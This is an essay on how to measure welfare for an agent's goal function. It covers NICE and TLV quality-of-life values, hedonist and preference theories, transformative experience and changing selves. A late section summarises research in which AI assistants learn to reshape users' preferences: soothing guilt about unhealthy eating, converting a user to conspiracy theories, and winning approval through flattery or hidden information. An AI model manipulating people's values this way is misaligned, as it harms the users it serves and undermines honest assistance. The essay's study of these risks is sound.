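The Swedish rules have recently changed. TLV (2025), the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidises, proposed new guidelines and the repeal of its older advice on economic evaluations. TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026) has applied since 1 October 2026. Under these guidelines, the values must start from reports by patients in the relevant condition on how they experience their health-related quality of life, collected through a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D or a direct method such as the time trade-off. Companies that use a questionnaire must state which system they used to convert the answers into values, but the guidelines do not require one based on patients' own valuations. As written, the rule seems to let a company collect Swedish patients'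 answers and convert them using the preferences of people who have never been ill. If so, the difference between Sweden and Britain could become quite small, because British patients fill in the questionnaire too.

The United Kingdom still uses the public's values, but it is replacing the old set. NICE rejected a new value set for England, published in 2018, after independent reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling. Throughout 2025 it relied on preferences collected in the early 1990s, and it converted answers from the five-level questionnaire to fit them. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, the switch had to wait for the publication of a newer set and a consultation, which NICE (2026) held from 15 April to 13 May. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that on 27 August 2026 NICE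 confirmed it would adopt the set by Rowen and colleagues. Under the plans NICE consulted on, the new values would apply only to evaluations that begin after it publishes its updated manuals.

To estimate the effect, researchers working for NICE recalculated 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, such as those for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. If the cost of a treatment stays the same, a 59% rise means the agency now credits it with 37% fewer QALYs (1 − 1/1.59). NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off, and Lamb warns that some patients could lose access to medicines.

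Treatments for migraine and psoriasis lost value because a new sample of the public, answering a newer version of the questions, made different trade-offs about health states most of them had only imagined. The people with these conditions did not report feeling any different. NICE describes the new values as more accurate, and they probably are a better record of what the British public now prefers.

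## Is experienced utility the right measure of welfare?

A value set that records the British public's preferences more accurately will measure patients' welfare better only if those preferences are a guide to how well patients' lives go. Philosophers disagree about whether they are, and about what it would mean for the elderly man to be wrong about his future home, because they disagree about what welfare is.

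### What a prediction is worth on each account

For a hedonist, the man's prediction is an estimate, like a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. If he expects to feel better in the flat but would in fact feel better in the care home, he is wrong about his welfare, however much he wants the flat. His prediction also has no special authority, so if the records of people who have already moved give a more accurate forecast of his moods than his own, the agent should use them.

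A preference theorist (someone who accepts a desire theory of welfare) holds that good experiences are among the things people want, but that people may want other things more. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) gives the examples of a monk who fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling and a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful. Neither of them was forecasting enjoyment, so their choices aren't forecasting errors. The same is true of the elderly man if he wants to stay in his street even though he knows he would be more cheerful near his daughter.

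But many wants depend on forecasts. The man may want the flat only because he expects to be miserable in the care home. Preference theorists often deal with this by counting informed preferences, the ones a person would have after learning the relevant facts. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying such preferences, rather than the view that satisfying them is merely evidence of welfare. An agent could try to find the man's informed preference by telling him how people like him have felt after each kind of move. If he then chooses the care home, his earlier choice depended on a bad forecast. If he still wants the flat, either he cares about something besides his mood or he doubts that he resembles those people, and the agent can ask him which.

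The agent's choice of what to tell him may affect the answer. A page of averages and an afternoon with one lonely tenant would both inform him, but they might lead him to different preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay concedes that different ways of idealising a preference, of which there are many, can produce significantly different results. It also suggests a position between the two theories: when someone has a preference about an experience, the brain's response to having it should arguably count for more than the person's prediction or memory of it. That is plausible for the taste of a dish, but it does not help with the monk, who already knows that fasting is unpleasant.

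An objective list theorist can include pleasure on the list, but also needs other predictions, such as how many friends the man will see and how much of his day he will control. These may be easier to get right than his moods, since the agent can look up how often residents have visitors. Weighting the items is difficult because someone has to decide how much low mood a close friendship makes up for, and on this theory neither the man's feelings nor his wants settle that.

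### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against judging a life only by how it feels. Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone inside it would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. People could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside they would not know they were in the machine. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely to have the experience of it.

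If he is right, two lives can feel exactly alike and still differ in how good they are for the people who live them. Both lives would have the same total utility, because total utility depends only on instant utility.

Some hedonists reply that people refuse for reasons unrelated to what makes a life good. They may fear that the machine will break down, worry about the family they would leave behind, or be attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested the last possibility by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could either stay or go back to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half chose to stay. This suggests that attachment to a familiar life partly explains the usual refusal. However, the result only weakly supports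 hedonism, because about half chose to leave without being promised that they would feel better outside.

Hedonists can also accept that almost everyone would refuse the machine and say that they would be making a mistake. This is consistent, because a theory of what is good for people need not be a theory of what they want. But it weakens one of the arguments for adding up moments. Part of the support for total utility came from people's considered choice of the shorter of two painful episodes. A hedonist who relies on considered choices about cold water needs a reason to dismiss them when they concern the machine. The best reason available is that the only thing at stake in the cold water was how it felt. That explains why those choices favour total utility, but it doesn't justify applying the same standard where people think more is at stake.

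### Contentment in bad conditions

Amartya Sen objects that people who have no prospect of anything better learn to be content with what they have, and that their contentment then hides how badly off they are. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, summarises Sen's examples of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, each of whom may judge that life is going well.

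Such contentment could badly distort an agent's allocations. Suppose an agent can give a grant to one of two people and compares their average moods over the same period, on a scale from 0 to 10. The grant would raise the labourer's mood from 6 to 6.5. It would raise the mood of a rich man, who is miserable because he had to dismiss his driver, from 5 to 6.5. An agent that adds up instant utility would give the grant to the rich man.

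Hedonists can answer part of this by pointing out that Sen's examples concern judgements about a whole life. A woman may tell an interviewer that she is satisfied with her marriage and still be frightened every evening when her husband comes home, and experience sampling would detect that fear. She may also be unable to predict how much she would enjoy earning her own money, since she has never done it. Her prediction is then at fault, and a hedonist will want the agent to rely on the experience of women who have made the change.

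In some cases, a person's moods will still really be about as good as they would be in better conditions. Hedonists then have to say that the deprivation does the person little harm, although they can add that it may harm others or be unjust. Many people find this conclusion unacceptable, for much the same reason that Loewenstein and Ubel rejected mood as the sole standard for paraplegia and kidney failure. But a measure of present preferences can miss the loss too, because a woman who has given up hope of an education may have stopped wanting one. Preference theorists have to appeal to what she would want if she were better informed, while an objective list theorist can count the missing education as a loss.

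### The separate value judgement

Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, adds the case of the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and received no reward for it. A complete record of his instant utility might well look worse than that of someone with an unremarkable life, but he might still have preferred the life he had.

A hedonist could reply that van Gogh's hours absorbed in painting may have felt much better than the legend suggests. Another answer is that the paintings made his life valuable to everybody else, though it was bad for him. A person's welfare does differ from the worth of what the person does, and this distinction suits a martyr who knowingly gives up his own good. It fits van Gogh less well if he would have said that painting made his own life go well.

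Kahneman and colleagues don't try to settle such cases. Their axioms specify how to add up the moments of an episode, but they don't imply that the episode with the higher total is better for the person overall. That conclusion requires the "separate value judgment" they mention at the start.

They also offer two ways to understand total utility, the second of which depends more on the judgement that experience is what matters. On the first, judging a past episode is a task that people can do well or badly, like speaking grammatically. Someone who says that a longer episode contained less pain, when it contained more, has made an error whether or not pain is all that matters. On the second, total utility is what a benevolent social planner would want to maximise. An ethical goal function is for such a planner, so its designers must decide whether experience is what matters in the choice at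 hand.

Read finds it unsettling that a paper called *Back to Bentham?* makes this reservation, because everything else in Bentham's theory rested on the judgement that pleasure and pain are what matter. He asks what someone would have to establish before making that judgement. The requirements include a measurement that covers everything the person feels, which a scale for pain alone does not. It must also be possible to add the episode to a life without changing any other part of it. Finally, the episode should have no important effects on other people, since a profiteer's pleasant afternoon is not a good outcome merely because he enjoyed it. Read could not think of any episode that was independent of the rest of a life. He tentatively concludes that, short of measuring a whole life, there may be few or no cases in which anyone can make the judgement with confidence.

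The two toasters nearly meet Read's requirements, as long as the shock leaves no burn and nobody else is in the kitchen. His condition is stricter than a comparison needs, because side effects matter only if they are large enough to change which option is better. But the choice of a home fails every requirement except perhaps the first, because it will affect nearly everything the man does, and his daughter's life as well.

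A designer could judge, more modestly, that experience is one of several relevant considerations. Read thinks this is almost always true and therefore not very useful. It is more useful in a goal function, where each consideration has a weight. Giving experience all the weight amounts to hedonism, while giving it 0.4 of the total weight means that other things together matter more. The designer cannot determine which weight is right by measuring the man's moods.

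Kahneman changed his own view of welfare. His work with Riis had already considered people's evaluations of their lives alongside their moods, and according to *Happiness fast and slow* (2024), he eventually embraced life satisfaction. This does not refute hedonism, because people can care about having a satisfying life story even if that is not what is good for them.

### Do people choose what they think will make them happier?

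If happiness were the only thing people wanted for themselves, they would choose whatever they predicted would make them happier, except when they made a mistake or sacrificed for others. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They described pairs of options and asked people both questions in the title. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that allow only six.

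In 83% of cases on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to be better for their well-being. The figure varied widely with the scenario and how the researchers asked the question. Some of the disagreements between choice and predicted well-being ran systematically in one direction, so they weren't all random errors. Even after allowing for predicted well-being, Benjamin and colleagues could partly explain people's choices by the effects people expected on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status.

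The 83% figure is encouraging for a designer because it suggests that predictions of happiness and choices will often support the same action, in which case the agent doesn't need to decide between them. But it is also a little misleading, because the choice of measure affects the agent's action only when the two disagree, and substituting one for the other will then always be wrong on at least one account of welfare.

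These choices were hypothetical, so people may not have answered as they would act. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) later examined a decision with real consequences. It surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts to the national matching programme. The students also ranked the posts by how happy or satisfied they expected to be there, and described features such as prestige. The study then compared the trade-offs between features implied by the students' choices with those implied by their predicted well-being. The two sets of trade-offs differed substantially, though those based on predicted life satisfaction were closer to the students' choices than those based on predicted happiness.

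Neither study shows whether people later felt as they had expected. A student who gave up expected happiness for prestige may have cared about prestige itself, or may have wrongly expected it to bring some other benefit. Hedonists can treat all the disagreements as mistakes or as sacrifices for others, but they will find it harder to explain why someone who wants only to be happy would choose a post while predicting that another would make him happier. Preference theorists have the simpler explanation that people want purpose and control as well as happiness.

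### Preferences as evidence

These results count against using choices as a direct measure of happiness, but choices might still be a good measure of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend this view in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, though they deny that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. They argue that people often want things for the sake of others, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson instead treat preferences as evidence of welfare, which is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

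Hausman develops the view in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. As Hersch sets it out, a person's choice is evidence of what promotes her well-being if she has true beliefs about the available options, is a competent judge of what promotes her well-being, and is trying to promote it. Someone who drinks poison because she doesn't recognise the word "arsenic" fails the first condition. Someone who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger may understand her options, but she isn't trying to promote her own well-being, so her choice isn't evidence that going hungry is good for her.

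The same conditions are a useful test of the numbers that might go into an ethical goal function, whether they come from choices, predictions or moral judgements.

| Evidence | Does the person know the options? | Is the person a good judge? | Does it concern the affected person's own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's choice between the homes | Only if he has seen both | Doubtful, since he may not foresee how he will adapt | Partly, as he may be trying to spare his daughter |
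| His prediction of how he would feel in each | Only if he has seen both | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, but only as far as feelings go |
| The neighbours' scores for a film of his move | Only as far as the film shows them | Doubtful, since they must imagine his life | No, they score what they approve of |
| The students' choices in traffic dilemmas | Only as far as the description goes | Doubtful, since they must imagine the injuries | No, they choose what a vehicle should do to strangers |

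Asking the man to predict which home would feel better to him has one clear advantage over watching him choose, because his concern about his daughter has much less influence on his answer. But the question also leaves out whatever he values for himself besides feeling good, so an agent needs a separate reason to treat feelings as a sign of welfare. The condition about good judgement is the hardest to meet, because people often fail to foresee how they will adapt.

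Applying these conditions seems to require knowing what welfare is, which is the question the evidential view was meant to avoid. Hausman instead appeals to platitudes, for example that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch suggests that policymakers could use these platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that the strategy is incomplete until someone shows that preferences are reliable enough.

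Hersch objects instead that platitudes can support reports of life satisfaction and records of momentary experience as well as they support choices, so when the measures disagree, the evidential view gives no reason to favour one of them. His example is the dispute over whether economic growth makes countries happier. If incomes rise while life satisfaction doesn't, a government that follows income will pursue growth, while one that follows life satisfaction may not. Hersch concludes that policymakers must commit to a theory of welfare, choose a measure for practical reasons, or give up trying to promote welfare.

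This is convincing about economic growth but less so about his other example, the patients whose preferences follow the peak-end rule. Extra pain with no benefit is clearly bad for someone, and people's choices when they see both episodes described suggest that they judge poorly from memory. In that case, Hausman's conditions therefore favour the record of experience over the choice. The conditions no longer help when people are well informed, have thought about the matter and still choose the option they expect will feel worse. Justifying an agent that overrules these people requires an argument for hedonism, while justifying one that defers to them requires an argument against hedonism or for their right to decide.

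### Opportunity instead of welfare

Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider using experienced utility to appraise public projects. Governments often value such projects by asking people in surveys what they would pay for them. The answers depend partly on forecasts, so the focusing illusion and neglect of adaptation can make the stated preferences inconsistent. Kahneman and Sugden suggest that measuring experience directly, with the day reconstruction method, might avoid these errors. An agency would ask people who already live beside a park or a motorway how they felt yesterday, instead of asking others what they would pay to have the park or avoid the motorway.

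The economist Robert Sugden has since defended a different standard in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that economists should stop advising an imaginary planner who wants to make people's lives go well. They should instead address people themselves and look for arrangements that each person could accept as being to their own advantage. For Sugden, this means giving people more opportunity to get whatever they may want, even if their wants are inconsistent, so he doesn't need to find out which of a person's conflicting choices reveals their welfare. Chater (2022), in *What is the point of behavioural public policy?*, likewise proposes a contractarian approach, based on agreement, as an alternative to maximising happiness or preference satisfaction.

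*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) contains emails from 2015 in which Sugden and Kahneman argued about one way of keeping a planner's standard. Kahneman thought that people often regard some of their choices as closer to their "true self" than others, such as those they make when calm and with time to think. As evidence, he described an informal study in which people said whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount of cash. People who refused to replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while those who answered in the reverse order kept to their decision to buy. Kahneman inferred that people trusted their answer about cash more.

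Sugden replied that this still assumes a hidden preference that the planner can discover, because people would need stable views about which circumstances bring out their true selves. He doubted that people have such views. Kahneman agreed that some conflicts have no answer, and that people who see that their choices contradict each other are then "dumbfounded". By the end, the two agreed that any hidden preferences need not be fully rational, but they still disagreed about how often people have them.

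The elderly man might prefer the care home on the morning after a fall and the flat on a sunny afternoon. Kahneman would have the agent ask him which mood he trusts. An agent that followed Sugden's standard would try to keep both choices open, perhaps by offering him a month in the care home while it holds the flat for him. That would also give him some experience to judge by. But the flat would stand empty for a month when somebody else needs it, and at some point the agent has to let one of the two places go.

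Opportunity is a poor guide for people who cannot make good use of it. The amnesiac can choose either toaster every morning, but being free to choose the left one does him no good. Moreover, Sugden disputes the assumption that someone should measure people's welfare and maximise it on their behalf, as a designer does by building an agent to maximise predicted happiness. His argument doesn't show that experience is the wrong measure of welfare.

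### Against preferences as the basis of AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act according to human values, have mostly relied on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this practice and divides it into four assumptions: that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent; that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility; that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that a system serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences.

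Systems that learn from behaviour often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. The standard formula is the logit model from the traffic experiment with one more number, β. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how consistently the person picks what is better. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If β is 1 and two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time.

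The formula allows for random slips around the right answer, but many human errors are not random. A system that fits the formula to the amnesiac's breakfasts will assign a higher probability to its mistaken conclusion as it collects more data. We also cannot tell from behaviour alone what kind of errors someone makes. If β is −1 and the utilities are −2 and −1, the formula gives the same probabilities as before, so a person who usually gets what he wants would behave identically to one who usually avoids it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not reliably rule out such possibilities.

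Asking people for predictions, or recording their experience, would supply some of the missing information. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise other objections, some of which also apply to a single happiness score. People may hold values that they cannot reduce to one scale, such as loyalty to a place and closeness to a daughter. When asked for a preference, they often construct one from their reasons rather than recalling one they already had. Their preferences also change with time and context, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy. A preference theorist can answer some of these objections with informed preferences or a richer model of how people choose, but must still say whose preferences count and whether to satisfy cruel ones.

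Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a housing agent would aim to do what a good housing officer does. Such an officer would tell the man honestly what each home is like, give him time to decide, and not move him out of his street just because a model predicts a higher average mood elsewhere. She would also want to know how earlier tenants had fared, because part of doing her job well is caring whether people are miserable in the homes she finds for them. The people negotiating her role would therefore still have to agree on how much weight she should give to a tenant's likely feelings when he wants something else.

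## Can people predict experiences that will change them?

A tenant's priorities may change after he moves. The elderly man puts independence first today, but after a year of shared meals he might care more about company. Even an officer who predicted the man's feelings perfectly would have to decide whether to go by what the man values now or what he will come to value. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices people cannot predict their feelings at all, because nobody can imagine the experience beforehand. Her main example, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), is becoming a parent.

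### Paul's argument

People can imagine many things they have never tried. An article from the John Templeton Foundation gives the example of an avocado milkshake, which anyone who has had avocados and milkshakes can roughly imagine. Other experiences, which Paul calls epistemically transformative, teach people something they can't learn any other way. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. However much she reads about red objects, she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she steps outside. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values.

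For some people, having a child does both. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out Paul's argument using the decision whether to adopt. For a woman facing that decision, it runs as follows:

1. To compare the expected utilities of adopting and not adopting, she has to know how much she would value being a parent.
2. That depends partly on what it would be like for her to feel a parent's bond with a child and to be responsible for another life for years.
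3. She can find out what that is like only by becoming a parent. Novels, other parents' stories and her friends' children won't teach her.
4. She therefore can't calculate the expected utility of adopting, and cannot make the decision rationally in this way.

("Utility" here means how strongly she values an outcome all things considered, which may include more than how it feels.)

Adopting may also change her values. She may now value an evening with friends more than an evening with a child, but reverse that ranking once she is a parent. Even if she knew beforehand exactly what parenthood would be like, she would still have to decide which ranking to use.

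So she has two problems, ignorance and conflict, and people can have either one without the other. Someone about to try durian, a fruit that many people love and many hate, doesn't know what it will taste like, but one mouthful is unlikely to change what they care about. Fernando, in Pettigrew's example, has the conflict without the ignorance. He can bind himself now to giving 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to do so, but he already knows that by then he will want his children to have the money, so better forecasts won't help him.

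### Treating the unknown value as a risk

Paul still sees a role for decision theory, but she suggests asking how much the woman values discovering what parenthood is like, whether or not she turns out to enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that the woman can discover this only by becoming a parent, so the outcomes are the same as before, and Paul's proposal leaves out most of what makes them good or bad.

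Pettigrew and several other philosophers instead treat the unknown value like unknown weather. A walker who doesn't know whether it will rain gives rain a probability, and a woman who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can give probabilities to the possibilities. In Pettigrew's invented figures, 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, and her application is sure to succeed, the expected utility of adopting is

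0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should not adopt, even though 70% of parents value being parents. She reached this answer without imagining parenthood.

Paul thinks choosing like this would alienate the woman from her own decision, because she would be deferring to data about other people instead of consulting her own values. Pettigrew replies that she uses the data only as evidence about her own values. That is different from letting the majority settle a moral question for her, since the majority's opinion doesn't tell her what she herself thinks. His reply seems right if she weighs the evidence herself. Paul's worry has more force when an agent looks up the averages and decides for her.

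The philosopher Sarah Moss objects to the quality of the evidence. Figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, or for single parents with little help. If only 20% of adoptive parents rate parenthood at −12 and 70% rate it at 3, the expected utility becomes 0.7 and the woman should adopt. Moss argues that the woman's probabilities don't amount to knowledge as long as she cannot rule out such possibilities, and that a decision this important should rest on knowledge. Pettigrew thinks well-justified probabilities are enough. He also points out that the same problem arises in decisions that don't involve transformative experience. A doctor who knows that a treatment cures 98% of patients may not know whether it works as well for patients like hers.

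This ignorance therefore seems possible to remedy, at least where many people have already had the experience and can report on it. But parents report on parenthood after acquiring the values of parents. The woman may learn that she would very probably rate parenthood at 10 and still not want, today, to become someone who would rate it that way.

### Weighing one self against another

This second problem is serious for preference theorists, who have to say which preferences count when a person's preferences change. Hedonists don't have this problem, because they think a change in the woman's values affects her welfare only if it changes how her life feels.

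Pettigrew proposes to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of them all, using a weighted average of their utilities. With just a present and a later self, the formula is

utility of a life = α × (its value to the present self) + (1 − α) × (its value to the later self who lives it)

where α is the weight of the present self, between 0 and 1. Pettigrew applies this to Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to become a conservation officer. She likes having some freedom at work, so the police would frustrate her as she is now. But she has read that people's values tend to shift to fit their jobs, and she expects that police work would teach her to value conformity.

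| | Police officer | Conservation officer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Value to Aneri later, if she takes that job | 10 | 5 |
| Weighted average if α = 0.6 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8 | 5 |
| Weighted average if α = 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 | 5 |

She should join the police if α is below 5/7 (about 0.71) and take the conservation job if it is above. Her forecasts are the same in both rows, so she can't find out which row to use by researching police work further.

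Equal weights may look like the fair choice, but Pettigrew shows that they make it too easy to solve a problem by ceasing to mind it. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign for modest reforms or train herself to approve of things as they are. With reforms, she would value her situation at 4 both now and later. If she trains herself, its value is 2 by her present standards but 9 by her later ones. Equal weights give 4 for campaigning and 5.5 for learning to approve. (People who adapt to deprivation without meaning to create a similar difficulty for measures of welfare, but this woman would be doing it on purpose.)

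Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. If the approving self gets a weight of 0.2, learning to approve scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, so campaigning scores higher. Fernando's retired self likewise can't override his present self simply by resenting the donation intensely, because he gets less weight as his views become more extreme. Past selves can also count, especially if the present self benefits from their sacrifices.

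Pettigrew offers these as considerations a person might reasonably use, and he finds few strict rules. Having few rules makes it difficult to design an agent that acts for thousands of people, because the α it applies to them needs some justification, whereas Aneri may choose her own.

The average also requires that both selves use the same scale. Pettigrew rejects the method of setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, because an outcome's score can then rise without the person wanting it any more than before. Suppose the best outcome someone can imagine is 10 units above the worst, and a lemon ice cream is 5 units above the worst, which puts the ice cream at 0.5. If he then imagines a catastrophe 10 units worse than any he had thought of before, the ice cream rises to 15/20 = 0.75. Pettigrew argues that the other standard ways of comparing different people's utilities also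 fail for different selves, but that a closely related method works.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* questions whether preferences can be the standard at all. A woman might know that she will prefer to be single if she marries and prefer to be married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that her preferences provide no stable standard of how well off she would be, and that we risk incoherence if we say both that her preferences determine what is *better* for her and that her desires determine what is *good* for her.

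Some invented numbers show how that might happen. A positive number means she wants the life in question, and a negative number means she wants to avoid it.

| | Value of being married | Value of being single |
|---|---|---|
| To her if she marries | 2 | 4 |
| To her if she stays single | −2 | −4 |

A woman deciding whether to marry will want the life she has if she marries, but not if she stays single. Marriage therefore seems good for her and single life bad. But once she is married, she will prefer single life to the married life she wants, and by that preference single life is better for her.

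If she is indifferent today, Pettigrew's method does recommend marriage, because the 2 she would give to marriage as a wife is higher than the −4 she would give to single life as a single woman. Pettigrew acknowledges that this kind of result can look paradoxical, because she will then wish she had chosen otherwise. But she would have wished that in either case, and at least she will have a life she wants. The recommendation depends on comparing values from two different selves, so anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless still faces Bykvist's difficulty.

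### Being glad afterwards

A correct prediction that the later self will be glad of a choice can still be a poor reason to make it. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby and currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Deborah knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she won't wish she had waited, since waiting would have given her a different child. But this is a poor reason to conceive now, because her gladness depends on a bond that the decision itself creates, and she would be just as glad of the other child if she waited.

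The same difficulty affects attempts to influence people for their own good, such as nudges, which steer people towards an option without forcing them. A common test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether people approve of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values changed. Pettigrew takes up this worry in a paper on nudges.

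### Agents that change what people want

An AI agent could learn to exploit this without anybody intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore helps her eat badly without guilt, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

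Designers usually train such systems to maximise a reward function, which scores what the system does. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so he scores the first showing −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him.

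If the scores record how Bob feels at each moment, their sum is his total utility. The rule Kahneman and colleagues defend for adding up moments therefore gives no reason to leave Bob alone, unless his new beliefs make him or other people feel worse later. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who can have either of two sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, the system will always do better over a long enough period by changing the person, because the later advantage keeps adding up until it exceeds any initial loss.

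They go on to compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can prevent a change of mind |
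| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Leaves no room for helping people improve on these |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of the moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still favour influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to justify that choice |
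| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rank the result below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A system could rely on what people wanted at the start, much as a society does when it writes its values into a goal function in advance. This would protect Bob as he is at the beginning. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him the material, and would convert him again if he ever lost interest. Updating the function at intervals, as Aliman and Kester propose, might not help, because by then Bob would sincerely ask for more of the same. Going by initial wishes can also lead people into lives they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his first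 ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would give every further step a score of −10.

Final reward has the weakness shown in Deborah's case. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people compare a model's answers after reading them. A model may then learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information instead of giving better answers.

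Having the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives, because it gains nothing from changing someone if the benefit comes too late to count. But it creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust its recommendations less later. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. They also show that we cannot identify undesirable influence from the numbers alone. A child who hates the first violin lesson and comes to love playing could have the same scores as Bob, −100 and then +100. A preference theorist can distinguish the two cases by discounting preferences that depend on false beliefs, as Bob's do. This doesn't settle Aneri's case, because she would make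 no factual mistake by coming to value conformity.

Pettigrew's weights could protect Bob too. If his present self has more than half the weight, converting him gets a negative score. But Pettigrew designed the method for someone making her own decision. An agent that recalculated the weights as Bob changed could still convert him in small steps, each to values close to those he held at the time.

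ParetoUD is the most careful of the eight, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction. It is less restrictive for the elderly man, because inaction would leave him in a flat whose stairs he can't manage. Suppose he values independence most now but would come to value company most in the care home, and both offers are better than staying where he is by either standard. ParetoUD then permits both offers, since one is best by his present values and the other by his later ones, and the agent still has to choose between them.

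## What goes wrong when an agent maximises predicted utility?

Suppose the society has chosen between the man's present values and his later ones, and wants the agent to maximise experienced utility by one fixed standard. The agent can only predict experienced utility, so it maximises its predictions instead. Whether this leaves anyone worse off depends on what kind of errors the predictions contain.

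### When the substitution is harmless

Let X_a be the total experienced utility that would follow if the agent took action a. Let P_a be the prediction the agent uses for that action, and let I be all the information available when it chooses. The substitution is harmless if, for every action,

P_a = E[X_a | I]

where the right-hand side is the expected (average) experienced utility of a, given I. The proof takes two lines:

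1. The agent chooses the action a* with the highest prediction, so P_a* ≥ P_a for every action a.
2. Since each prediction equals the expected experienced utility, E[X_a* | I] ≥ E[X_a | I] for every a, so no other action has a higher expected experienced utility.

The predictions don't have to come true in each case. Suppose half of the people similar to the elderly man come to love a certain home and rate it 10, while the other half put up with it and rate it 4. If the agent can't tell which half he belongs to, the right prediction is 7, although his actual experience will be a 10 or a 4.

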